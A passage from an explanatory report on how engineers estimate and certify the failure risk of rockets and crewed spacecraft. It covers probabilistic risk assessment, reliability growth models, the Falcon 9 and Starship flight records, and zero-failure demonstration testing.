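These retrospective figures also come from models, and they fit the flight record only loosely. If every early flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 8 per cent. Either the Shuttle was lucky, or the analysts overestimated the risk because they knew about both accidents.

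Even so, earlier forecasts compare poorly with the retrospective figures, as *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) shows. One analysis had put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in 35. Two partial risk assessments gave 1 in 131 and 1 in 234, and the full model gave between 1 in 161 and 1 in 90.

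Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a thorough PRA could have found before the accidents. In the retrospective model, they replaced the probabilities of the two fatal surprises, booster failure and debris strikes, with the low values that analysts assigned after NASA had dealt with them. The first-flight risk dropped from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. For the period just before Challenger, the retrospective estimate of the risk was about five times what such a PRA would have found. The gap is probably an underestimate, because the calculation removes only the lessons of the two accidents and keeps everything else NASA had learned.

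A fault tree follows the connections that engineers designed, such as a pump feeding an engine. Challenger and Columbia failed through unintended connections. Hot gas leaking from one of Challenger's boosters burned into the fuel tank, and foam from Columbia's fuel tank punctured the edge of a wing. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that PRA generally works well for combinations of component failures but usually misses interactions of this kind. Tests of separate subsystems tend to miss them too.

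The gap varies between systems. Early Atlas rockets failed about three times as often as their known risks implied, and rockets in the Soviet family that includes Soyuz failed about ten times as often. Delta rockets failed about as often as their known risks implied, because their designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in Delta's predecessor, Thor. For nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale modern PRA, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Three had occurred in about 15,000, which is four times the predicted rate. An analyst could multiply a PRA result by a factor like these, but choosing a factor between one and ten means deciding which earlier systems resemble the new one.

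### Requirements that flights cannot verify

NASA nevertheless relies on PRA, because its safety requirements are too strict to verify by flying. The commercially built spacecraft that take astronauts to the International Space Station must have a probability of loss of crew no higher than 1 in 270. The formula for trials without a failure shows that NASA would need 187 flights without a loss to claim that figure with 50 per cent confidence, and 621 to claim it with 90 per cent. The Shuttle made 135 flights in thirty years. Benjamin and colleagues write that verifying such requirements therefore depends heavily on PRA and similar models.

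They propose that NASA leave a margin, so that the known risks plus an allowance for unknown ones stay within the limit. If the true risk were five times the modelled risk, as it was before Challenger, the modelled risk would have to be 1 in 1,350 for the spacecraft to meet a limit of 1 in 270. A vehicle that reuses proven parts might need a much smaller margin, as Delta did.

The limits for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, are much looser. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports loss-of-crew limits for the first two landings of about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. This leaves about 1 in 117 for the rest of the mission, including launch and return. If both missions only just met the 1 in 30 limit, the chance of losing at least one crew would be 6.6 per cent.

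The landers also depend on operations with no flight record. SpaceX's lander must refuel from a depot in Earth orbit, and nobody has attempted refuelling on that scale. Analysts can assign probabilities to the pumps and valves, but much of the risk may come from how the whole sequence behaves. In March 2026 the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* accompanied an audit that found gaps in testing and in crew survival analyses, which examine whether astronauts could live through a catastrophic event. Leonard David's *Moon Lander Providers New NASA Office of Inspector General Report Flags Issues* quotes the audit's finding that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface.

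SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* adds that, according to the auditors, NASA's uncrewed demonstration flights will not follow the principle of "test like you fly", which means testing under real mission conditions. The risk model will therefore have less evidence for some steps than it might have had. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that advises NASA, had already given a sharp warning in February. Later that month, NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing. The NASA Office of Inspector General now lists that landing as Artemis IV.

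### Building a first-flight estimate from early failures

Cross and Vesely list the early-flight risks that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for a mature vehicle leaves out or underestimates: design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation and environmental effects. Some of these faults make several parts fail together, and developers run too few full-system tests to find all of them. Cross and Vesely keep the structure of a parts-based estimate but take the probabilities from the first two flights of new American vehicles.

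They grouped the 15 failures in those 151 flights by the type of part that failed, and divided each count by the number of parts of that type flown. They then applied the rates to a hypothetical two-stage rocket with three liquid-fuel engines and two solid motors on its first stage and two engines on its upper stage. In the table, avionics means the onboard electronics and software, the fairing is the shell that protects the payload, and thrust vector control is the machinery that steers the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles.

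| Part | Failures and number flown | Number on the new rocket | Failure probability | With credit for proven parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 in 151 | 1 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 in 203 | 3 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| Solid motors | 1 in 161 | 2 | 0.0124 | 0.0035 |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 in 148 | 2 | 0.0402 | 0.0049 |
| Stage separation | 3 in 220 | 1 | 0.0136 | 0.0136 |
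| Fairing separation | 3 in 149 | 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| Thrust vector control | 1 in 512 | 7 | 0.0136 | 0.0087 |
| Whole rocket | 15 in all | | 0.134 | 0.0898 |

The bottom row of the table is one minus the chance that every part works, so it is slightly lower than the sum of the column. The invented rocket's chance of failure, 0.134, is higher than the average of 1 in 10 because it has more engines than most. Adding up the risks of the parts is better than using a single rate for all new rockets, but each row is based on three failures or fewer. The rate for thrust vector control is based on one. With one observed failure, a 90 per cent confidence interval on the expected number runs from 0.05 to 4.7, so that rate could be twenty times too high or nearly five times too low.

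In the last column, Cross and Vesely give credit only for parts that have flown before. They assume that the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and their steering come from earlier rockets, and treat them as if they had already flown five times on the new one. This lowers the total by about a third, to 0.0898, which they round down to 0.089.

Flight credit changes the estimate a great deal. For the whole rocket, Cross and Vesely's estimate falls from 0.134 to 0.070 after one clean flight and to 0.013, or 1 in 75, after ten. Those figures match a beta prior with the weight of only 1.1 flights, close to the weight that Hong and Kim gave their old launches. Analysts can give the full ten flights of credit to an assurance programme that finds and corrects every hidden defect before launch, which would cut the first-flight estimate by a factor of ten. Cross and Vesely expect analysts to justify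 the credit they claim with evidence such as extra tests and the history of each part, but the amount is still a judgement.

To connect the early estimate to an ordinary PRA, they use a mixture formula:

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

p₀ is the PRA's estimate for the mature vehicle and pₑ is the estimate from early flights. The weight f is 1 for a part with no credit and falls towards 0 as the part matures. For the upper-stage engines, five flights of credit give f = 0.12. If the PRA estimate of each engine's failure probability were 0.001, the combined estimate would be 0.88 × 0.001 + 0.12 × 0.0203, or 0.0033. The weights f and 1 − f add up to 1, so the formula does not count the same risk twice.

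The formula gives the PRA's own figure once a design counts as mature, which Cross and Vesely put at about ten flights. That suits defects that appear early and get fixed. But after 24 flights without losing a crew, the Shuttle's risk was still about 1 in 10 by Hamlin's retrospective estimate. Its seals had shown warning signs, but NASA had not removed the cause. Cross and Vesely caution that new technologies may fail in ways no earlier vehicle has, and that analysts should allow for this when they grant credit.

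### Scoring human causes

Another proposal does not use component failure rates. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2018) argue that rockets seldom fail because a part wears out or breaks at random. In the accidents they reviewed, 87 per cent of root causes were human, such as insufficient testing and engineering mistakes, and less than 9 per cent were hardware failures.

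Williams and colleagues scored 21 launch vehicle failures on twelve kinds of root cause, from 0 for no problem to 1 for a severe one. The totals ran from 0.10 to 6.25. The vehicles involved had made 359 flights, and the other 338 counted as successes with a score of zero. To assess a new design, an expert scores it the same way, counts how many of the 21 failures scored no higher, and divides by 359.

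Williams and colleagues tried the method on the Centaur G-Prime, an upper stage that NASA developed for the Shuttle and the Air Force later flew on its Titan IV rocket. They gave the stage a score of 4.20, based on documents from the 1980s and a history of the programme. Sixteen of the failures scored lower, so the predicted failure probability was 16/359, or 4.46 per cent. The stage later failed once in 15 attempts, or 6.67 per cent, which they call reasonable agreement.

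One failure in 15 flights is too little data to distinguish a good prediction from a bad one. A stage with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of failing exactly once in 15 flights, and so does a stage with a rate of 20 per cent. The test was also not independent, because the 21 failures that the method uses as its base include this one.

The formula also never gives a failure probability above 21/359, or 5.85 per cent, even for a design with the worst possible score. The Soviet N-1 moon rocket failed on all four of its flights and received the highest scores in the set, yet a new rocket with the same score would get a predicted failure probability of less than 6 per cent. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that successful launches would probably have had non-zero scores if anyone had assessed them. Scoring the successes would let them compare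 how often high-scoring and low-scoring vehicles fail, which the present formula doesn't do.

The reasons behind the prediction matched the outcome even less well than the number did. Williams and colleagues had given the stage its highest scores for team communication and systems engineering, and zero for software. The stage failed in 1999 because someone had entered a wrong constant in the flight software and later checks did not catch it. Williams and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the 15 years that had passed and to changes in the organisations that built and managed the stage. If they are right, an expert would have to rescore a design whenever a different organisation took it over.

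## Counting on reliability to grow through failures and fixes

New rockets fail largely because of mistakes in design, manufacture and assembly, and engineers can usually correct a mistake once it has caused a failure. After the correction, that failure is poor evidence about later flights. Analysts who model reliability growth therefore estimate how the failure probability falls over successive flights. They argue that for a rocket meant to fly a hundred times, the speed of this fall matters more than the starting probability. A fixed estimate based on similar vehicles or on the rocket's parts may be about right for one flight and wrong for most others.

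Reliability tends to improve quickly at first and then slowly, because the defects that cause the most failures usually appear first. Suppose a rocket has three hidden defects. One would destroy it on 1 flight in 5, another on 1 in 20 and the last on 1 in 100. Its chance of failing on its first flight is about 25 per cent. The worst defect will probably cause a failure within a few flights, and removing it cuts the chance of failure to about 6 per cent. The next defect takes 20 flights on average to cause a failure, and removing it cuts the chance to 1 per cent. The rarest takes 100 flights on average.

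Repairs don't always work completely. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) allows for this with a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which a repair reduces the probability of a particular failure. If the repair of the worst defect is 80 per cent effective, this rocket will fail on about 10 per cent of flights, rather than 6.

### Duane's straight line

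J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published the best-known observation about reliability growth in 1964. He studied several kinds of aircraft equipment as their manufacturers improved them. For each one he divided the total operating time by the number of failures so far, which gives the cumulative mean time between failures. When he plotted this against operating time, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fell along a straight line:

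θ = θ₀ × (T/T₀)^β

Here θ is the cumulative mean time between failures at operating time T, θ₀ is its value at some early time T₀, and β is the slope of the line. A slope of zero means no improvement. With a slope of 0.5, the mean time doubles whenever the operating time quadruples.

The cumulative figure lags behind the equipment's current state because it includes all the early failures. On Duane's line, the current mean time between failures is θ/(1 − β).

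Feynman counted 16 serious failures of the Shuttle's main engines, 13 of them in the first half of the running time, which implies a slope of about 0.7. With that slope, the correction raises the mean time between failures from a cumulative value of about 15,600 seconds to a current value of about 52,000. The failure probability is then roughly 1 in 100 per engine per mission, about five times Feynman's own rough estimate.

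Duane's line doesn't account for chance. In 1974 Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), gave it a statistical form known as the Crow-AMSAA model. In this model, failures occur at random, and the expected number by time T is λT^(1 − β), where λ sets the overall level. Analysts can estimate λ and β from the times of the failures, calculate confidence limits and test whether the equipment is improving at all. Hall's literature review covers 25 models for tracking reliability growth.

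### From operating time to flight numbers

A rocket's flights all last about as long as one another, so analysts can count flights instead of hours. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, wrote the reliability of flight number T as

R = 1 − αT^(−β)

where α is the probability that the first flight fails. The table works this out for three values of α that earlier records suggest: 10 per cent from Cross and Vesely's American vehicles, and 28 and 73 per cent from the FAA's experienced and new developers.

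| α | β | Failure on flight 1 | Failure on flight 10 | Failure on flight 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.45 | 28% | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 28% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.28 | 0.60 | 28% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 10% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.73 | 0.45 | 73% | 25.9% | 13.9% |

On the first flight, T^(−β) equals 1 whatever the slope, so the formula returns α. Anyone who uses it before a maiden flight has to get α from another source, such as similar vehicles, a parts-based estimate or a guess.

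A mistake in α also carries through to every later flight. With a slope of 0.45, the failure probability on flight 40 is always 19 per cent of α. The mistake has an even larger effect on the number of flights needed to reach a target. A rocket that starts with a 10 per cent failure probability would need about 370 flights to bring it down to 0.7 per cent, while one that starts at 28 per cent would need about 3,600.

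### The 2016 forecast for Falcon 9

NASA's commercial crew programme, which pays companies to carry astronauts, required the chance of losing the crew during ascent to be at most 1 in 1,000. Everett and Dezfuli asked whether SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket could become reliable enough to meet that limit. The crew dies during ascent only if both the rocket and the escape system fail. If the escape system works 85 per cent of the time, the rocket's chance of failure can be at most 1 in 150, which is a reliability of 99.3 per cent.

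At the time of the analysis, Falcon 9 had flown successfully 18 times and then failed on its nineteenth flight, in June 2015. Investigators believed that a strut holding a helium bottle inside an oxygen tank had snapped at a fifth of the load it was certified to carry. SpaceX stopped using those struts and tightened its checks on parts from suppliers.

Everett and Dezfuli combined this history with a prior on each of the two unknowns:

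- For α, they used a uniform prior.
- For β, they used a triangular distribution from −0.5 to 1 with its peak at 0.45. Negative values, for which they used a slightly different formula, mean that the rocket gets worse.

The peak came from two kinds of evidence. According to a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, nearly all reliability improvement tests have slopes between 0.3 and 0.6. Everett and Dezfuli also calculated slopes for the Shuttle (0.41) and for the Atlas V and Delta IV rockets (0.50 each). Their calculated slopes are Bayesian estimates, so they may partly reflect the prior used to get them.

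Everett and Dezfuli updated the priors by multiplying the probabilities of each flight's actual result, in order. The order matters because a failure on flight 19 is less likely than one on flight 1 if the rocket is improving. On the flight data alone, the best fit was a rocket that started with a 1 per cent chance of failure and slowly got worse. The prior reversed that conclusion because it gave improvement a probability of more than 80 per cent before counting any flights. They defended this by arguing that other rockets had improved and that one late failure could easily be bad luck.

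The forecast reliability at flight 20 was 93.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 83.9 to 99.1. With an escape system that worked 80 to 90 per cent of the time, the crew's risk on ascent would be between 1 in 81 and 1 in 160. By flight 40 the expected reliability rose only to 95 per cent. The chance that the rocket had reached the necessary 99.3 per cent was 3 per cent at flight 20 and 6 per cent at flight 40. Even if every flight from the twentieth on succeeded, the mean estimate would not reach 99.3 per cent until flight 129.

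They tried other priors, and the main conclusion held. They also calculated what the method would have forecast before each earlier flight. The forecast for the first flight, based only on the uniform prior, would have been too pessimistic. By the eighth flight, the forecast would have been more confident than the full record of 19 flights later justified.

### What Falcon 9 did next

Flights 20 to 40 all succeeded, as did flights 41 to 129. Falcon 9 did not fail in flight again until July 2024, when an upper stage left a batch of SpaceX's Starlink satellites in too low an orbit. By 29 November 2026 it had flown 706 times, with one failure in the 687 flights since the forecast, a rate of 0.15 per cent.

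The central forecast was far too pessimistic. If the failure probability had started at 6.2 per cent on flight 20 and fallen with a slope of 0.45, SpaceX should have expected about 14 failures in those 687 flights. The forecast's range included much more reliable rockets, so the record is consistent with the distribution as a whole.

The usual count omits one accident because the rocket never launched. In September 2016, a month before the conference at which Everett and Dezfuli presented their paper, a Falcon 9 exploded on the pad while the ground crew was loading propellant for an engine test. Astronauts now board before the propellant is loaded, so an analyst estimating the risk to a crew would have good reason to include the accident. Doing so doubles the failure rate to 0.29 per cent, still well below the 0.67 per cent that the 1 in 1,000 target allows.

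Part of the explanation is that SpaceX upgraded the rocket as well as repairing it. Only one of the 687 flights after the 2015 failure used the version that had failed. The growth formula has no term for a redesign. The new versions turned out to be much more reliable, but an analyst in 2016 could not have assumed that they would be.

### Averaging a rocket that keeps changing

In *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, Morse, Putney and Fragola found the opposite in the history of Centaur, an American upper stage that has flown on several rockets since the 1960s. They compared its overall failure rate with its rates over successive intervals. The overall rate understated the risk of the earliest launches by a factor of almost ten and overstated the risk of the latest by a factor of more than three. For example, an overall rate of 5 per cent would correspond to an early rate near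 50 per cent and a late rate below 2 per cent.

A growth curve fitted to all the launches fixes part of this problem. But Morse and colleagues found that several of Centaur's failures came from design changes made to improve the stage or adapt it to a new rocket. Each configuration had its own growth curve, and the curve for the whole family was an average of them. An analyst who estimates the next flight's risk from the end of the family curve will therefore be too optimistic if that flight uses a new configuration.

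Morse and colleagues also distinguish between the improvement of one system as engineers correct the causes of its failures and the general gain in knowledge from one generation of systems to the next. Like Williams and colleagues, they blame most failures on systemic defects and human errors rather than on components.

Analysts must judge how much a corrected failure should still count. Fragola and Booth (1989) raised this question in *Current Launch Vehicle Practice and Data Base Assessment* for the US Air Force, which wanted future rockets to be 99 to 99.9 per cent reliable when existing ones achieved 90 to 95. Suppose a rocket has failed twice in 20 flights, a raw failure rate of 10 per cent. If analysts believe that both repairs were 80 per cent effective, they can count each failure as 0.2 and get 2 per cent. This estimate credits the repairs but leaves out defects that haven't yet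 caused a failure, so it can be much too low when a vehicle has flown only a few times. Hall's methods also estimate how much of the remaining risk comes from failures nobody has seen.

A related weakness of a smooth curve is that the risk falls with every flight, even if nobody fixes anything. If the Shuttle had begun at Hamlin's retrospective estimate of 1 in 12 and improved with the slope of 0.41 that Everett and Dezfuli calculated, its risk on Challenger's last flight would have been about 1 in 45. Hamlin's own estimate had hardly changed by then.

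Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues (2012), in *Launch vehicle reliability growth*, apply the idea to choosing between designs that exist only on paper. A rocket that flies rarely may retire before it matures, so comparing two designs by their mature risk can favour the wrong one. They found that early success depends more on the heritage and maturity of a rocket's elements, which Cross and Vesely also credit, than on calculated component reliabilities. Their model needs little design detail and produced risk estimates for more than 20 vehicles in under two months.

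### Growth curves by size of rocket

The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on space systems, fits growth curves to more than 800 American and European launches and uses them to predict the success of upcoming national security missions. It fits separate curves for small, medium and heavy rockets. Medium rockets such as Atlas V, Delta IV and Falcon 9 have been the most reliable.

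The data for small rockets begin with 11 first flights. Seven succeeded and four appear to have failed, although the published summary leaves out the word "failed". That would be a failure rate of 36 per cent, with a wide margin of error because there were so few flights. The later part of the curve is also uncertain, because only one family of small rockets has flown more than 20 times.

Curves that pool many rocket families can also show growth where there is none. If five families have a constant failure rate of 40 per cent and another five have a constant rate of 10 per cent, the average on first flights is 25 per cent. If developers cancel the five worse families after ten flights, the average from flight 11 onward is 10 per cent, although no rocket has improved. Cancellations may explain some of the rise in reliability from 72 to 94 per cent that Yoo and Kim found between first flights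 and later ones.

### Planning to fail early

Some developers launch prototypes early and expect to lose some of them, accepting a higher α in the hope of a larger β. The extra early failures that the FAA notes in its draft circular do not show that this strategy is a mistake.

Suppose a cautious developer has an α of 0.28 and a slope of 0.3, while a developer who plans to learn from failures has an α of 0.73 and a slope of 0.6. The second developer's rocket becomes more reliable than the first's at about the 25th flight, but it has fewer total losses only after about 110 flights. Learning from failures therefore suits rockets that will fly very often. Falcon 9 made 165 orbital launches in 2025 alone, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. The strategy also needs failures that the developer can diagnose and tolerate repeatedly, which may not be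 true of advanced AI systems.

SpaceX is following this strategy with Starship, a very large rocket with two stages that it intends to reuse. The company tested the first booster and upper stage it flew more extensively on the ground than any others in the programme, according to *Ten flights in, the Starship Program has had successes and failures* (Weber, 2025). They still lasted less than four minutes in flight in April 2023.

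By 14 November 2026 Starship had flown 15 times, with ten successes and five failures on the usual count.

| Version | Flights | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 4 | 2 (flights 1 and 2) |
| 2 | 7 to 11 | 2 | 3 (flights 7, 8 and 9) |
| 3 | 12 to 15 | 4 | 0 |

Starship, like Centaur, improved within a version and had new failures after a redesign. On the curve with an α of 0.28 and a slope of 0.45, the chance that flights 7, 8 and 9 would all fail was about 1 in 750. Restarting the curve at flight 7, because the upper stage was new, raises the chance to about 1 in 100. This is still low, which suggests that the starting risk was higher than 28 per cent or that the early repairs achieved little. According to The Space Review, Flight 9 partly overcame the problems of the previous two flights. Its upper stage then lost control of its orientation and broke up on re-entry.

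Version 3 did better, though its record depends heavily on what counts as a failure. On its first flight, in May 2026, a booster engine shut down during the climb and others failed to run properly as the booster tried to return. The FAA required an investigation and closed its review in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). The usual count still lists the flight as a success. In September, Flight 14 became the first to reach orbit and released 26 satellites despite losing an engine on each stage, according to the company's summary in David (2026), *SpaceX Report*.

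On Flight 15, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time. The booster cut its return burn short after a low-fuel alarm and came down offshore. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX was still investigating the cause. If success requires the booster to return as planned, Flights 12 and 15 were failures.

For Flight 16, the raw record gives a failure probability of 33 per cent. The same growth curve gives 8 per cent if all 15 earlier flights count towards it, and 14 per cent if the count restarts with Version 3.

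## Requiring successful tests before certification

Growth estimates depend on which earlier flights an analyst counts and how much the analyst assumes repairs improved reliability. Advocates of demonstration testing hold that a claim about a system should rest on trials of that system, judged by a rule that everyone accepted before the results came in. If a preset number of trials all succeed, the developer can claim a stated reliability at a stated confidence.

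The best evidence for this view is that calculated reliabilities have been much too high. Guarro (2018), in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*, counted 37 failures in 597 launches since 1981, or about 1 in 16. Estimates of the chance of failure based on handbook failure rates for parts had typically been between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. The handbooks cover only random part failures, but Guarro found no launch failure with a random cause. The overwhelming majority came from mistakes in design or production. Unlike the record of similar vehicles, which mostly reflects other developers' mistakes, a test of the actual vehicle reflects the mistakes of its own developer.

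Agreeing in advance on what counts as a failed test also makes the results harder to reinterpret. Before the Challenger accident, officials treated partly eroded booster seals as proof of a safety margin. They could not have made that argument if NASA had agreed before the tests to count any erosion as a failure.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose a system has reliability R and its trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is R^n. A regulator wants a system this poor to pass only rarely, with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the zero-failure formula:

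n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

For a reliability of 0.90 at 95 per cent confidence, n is −2.996 divided by −0.105, or 28.4, so the developer needs 29 successes.

| Reliability to show | Trials at 50% confidence | Trials at 90% | Trials at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 failure in 270 | 187 | 621 | 808 |
| 1 failure in 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

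If every trial succeeds, the number of trials needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below a given limit is roughly three divided by that limit. A limit ten times lower therefore requires about ten times as many trials.

By the same formula, three straight successes support a reliability of at least 0.79 at 50 per cent confidence, but only 0.37 at 95 per cent. Fourteen support 0.95 at 50 per cent confidence and 0.81 at 95 per cent. Fifty per cent confidence is a weak standard, because a rocket that fails on average once in 20 flights has a 49 per cent chance of completing 14 flights without a failure.

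A stricter standard rejects many good systems. With 29 trials and no failures allowed, a rocket with a reliability of 0.95 passes only 23 per cent of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.99 passes 75 per cent of the time. To be likely to pass, a system must therefore be much more reliable than the developer hopes to claim.

A regulator can allow a failure, but must decide to do so before testing starts. Showing a reliability of 0.90 at 95 per cent confidence takes 46 trials if one failure is allowed. If a developer plans 29 trials with no failures allowed, and extends the series to 46 only after a failure, a system with a reliability of 0.90 passes 7 per cent of the time instead of less than 5. A developer who can restart the count after every failure, without fixing anything, will eventually pass with almost any system.

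### Trading flights for scrutiny

Large rockets cost too much for 29 test flights, let alone 299. Government customers accept fewer flights if their own engineers can examine the vehicle more closely. NASA (2008) set out its version of this tradeoff in policy directive NPD 8610.7D, which covers the agency's uncrewed payloads except those on its own Space Launch System. NASA revalidated the directive in May 2023 and lists its expiry date as May 2028.

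The directive sorts rockets into three risk categories and payloads into four classes. A category 1 rocket need not have flown before, and carries payloads whose owners accept a high risk. NASA's most valuable spacecraft need a category 3 rocket. A rocket can qualify for category 3 by flying successfully 14 times in a row in the same configuration, the number the formula gives for a reliability of 0.95 at 50 per cent confidence. It can also qualify with as few as three successes if NASA examines its design, manufacture and test results in more depth.

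Three successes alone support a reliability of only 0.79 at that confidence, so the audit has to supply the rest of the evidence. The formula can't convert an audit into a number of flights, so NASA has to judge how much credit the audit deserves, much as Cross and Vesely judged how many flights of credit to give a proven part.

In 2011 the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, agreed to coordinate how they certify new rockets. According to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, they based the strategy on NASA's directive and its practice of weighing a rocket's risk against the risk acceptable for each payload. The Space Force took over military launches when it separated from the Air Force in 2019. Like NASA, it offers several routes to certification, and those that require fewer flights involve more government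 analysis.

SpaceX took a three-flight route with Falcon 9, and the Air Force certified the rocket in May 2015. It failed the following month, on its nineteenth flight. The failure shows how much risk can remain after certification, though the certification may still have been correct, since a rocket with a reliability of 0.95 fails about once in 20 flights.

United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, chose a certification route for Vulcan that required two flights. Two successes support a reliability of at least 0.71 at 50 per cent confidence, so most of the evidence for certification came from reviews and audits. The Space Force lists 52 criteria, 18 reviews of subsystem design and testing, and 114 audits of hardware and software. On Vulcan's second flight, in October 2024, one of its two solid boosters lost its nozzle. The rocket still reached its planned orbit,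 and the Space Force certified it in March 2025 after reviewing the fault.

In February 2026 a solid booster malfunctioned again, this time on a military launch. The payload reached orbit, but the Space Force suspended military launches on Vulcan while engineers investigated. Both flights count as successes under a rule based only on whether the payload reached orbit.

Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit on both of its flights in 2025, but the Space Force had not certified it by the end of that year. The second flight carried NASA's two ESCAPADE probes, bound for Mars. NASA accepts more risk for this class of low-cost missions, so it could put the probes on a rocket that had flown only once.

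### Certifying spacecraft for crews

NASA required companies in its commercial crew programme to make one test flight without a crew and one with a crew, and to test or analyse the escape system. It also wanted the rocket to fly repeatedly in a fixed configuration. Demonstrating NASA's limit of 1 loss of crew in 270 flights would have taken hundreds of flights, which it did not require. It relied on its review of the companies' analysis for whatever the flights could not show.

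SpaceX's Crew Dragon flew to the International Space Station without a crew in March 2019. Six weeks later the same capsule exploded on a test stand, just before its escape engines were due to fire. Propellant had leaked into the system that pressurises those engines and wrecked a valve. The fault had not shown up during the flight because the engines had not fired in space.

SpaceX changed the design and tested the escape system during a real ascent in January 2020. NASA also required seven flights of the Falcon 9 version that would carry astronauts, which support a reliability of 0.91 at 50 per cent confidence. Before the crewed flight, NASA used risk models to estimate the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 276, just within the limit. Two astronauts flew that May, and NASA certified the spacecraft and rocket in November.

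Boeing tested the escape system of its Starliner capsule on the ground but relied on analysis to show that it would work during ascent. Starliner first flew in December 2019 without a crew. Its clock was 11 hours wrong, and it could not reach the International Space Station. On a second flight without a crew, in May 2022, it docked and landed although some thrusters shut down. Two astronauts then flew on it in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

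NASA published its investigation report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. It blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing, leadership mistakes and a breakdown in working culture. NASA and Boeing had already agreed that the next flight would carry only cargo.

If docking and landing are enough for success, each spacecraft had completed one successful flight to the station before carrying a crew. A rule based on that count would have treated them alike, despite the warning from the thruster trouble in 2022. Engineers had not established the root cause of that trouble before astronauts flew.

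### Getting more from each test

Engine makers can fire the same engine many times on the ground. In *Reliability as an Independent Variable Applied to Liquid Rocket Engine Test Plans*, Strunz and Herrmann compared the tests that American engines had to pass before flight. The F-1 and J-2 engines of the Saturn V Moon rocket originally had to demonstrate a formal reliability target. Programme managers gave up such targets because the firings cost too much, and the Shuttle's main engine had to be verified against a list of design requirements instead.

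| Engine | Firings required | Total seconds | Engines tested | Full-length burns per engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | 20 | 2,250 | 1 | 13.6 |
| J-2 | 30 | 3,750 | 2 | 3.8 |
| RL10 | 20 | 4,500 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Shuttle main engine | 10 | 5,000 | 2 | 4.8 |
| RS-68 | 12 | 1,800 | 2 | 3.6 |

These are only the final qualification tests. Counting development tests, the RS-68, which powered the Delta IV rocket, completed 183 firings before its first flight, totalling 18,945 seconds, or about 76 times its longest burn in flight. Seventy-six firings of that length without a failure, on an unchanged engine, would support a reliability of 0.96 at 95 per cent confidence. But engineers change an engine during development as they find faults, and a short firing can end before a fault that takes minutes to appear. Strunz and Herrmann therefore convert firings into equivalent missions, giving less weight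 to short ones.

Testing engines beyond their expected load or lifetime provides more evidence per engine. *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (Murphy, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a standard written for the US Space Force, requires at least four engines. One must run for four times its service life and the other three for twice theirs. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that so few engines generally cannot demonstrate reliability statistically, so they ask for margin instead. An engine must also complete a burn 10 per cent longer than any planned in flight and run slightly outside its normal range of thrust and fuel mixture.

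Under the Weibull distribution, which Murphy and colleagues name among the bases for their sample sizes, running an engine for longer can replace extra trials. The chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/η)^β), where η sets the typical lifetime and β describes how quickly wear increases the risk. If R is the chance of surviving one service life, the chance of surviving k lives is R^(k^β). One engine that survives k lives therefore counts as k^β trials of one life each.

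With β at 2, the engine that runs for four lives counts as 16 trials and the other three count as four each. The total of 28 supports a reliability of 0.90 at 95 per cent confidence. With β at 1, meaning the engine doesn't wear out, the same tests count as only 10 trials and support 0.74. The gain depends on an assumption about wear and applies only to failures from wear, so running an engine for four lives doesn't show that it will start reliably.

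Engineers can also measure how well an item works instead of recording only whether it passed. Benedict calculated that showing 99.9 per cent reliability at 70 per cent confidence would take about 1,200 explosive devices for each type of destructive test. A tester who measures performance and assumes it follows a known distribution might need only six. Benedict warned that the assumption could be grossly misleading about rare failures, because six samples cannot show the shape of the distribution at its extremes.

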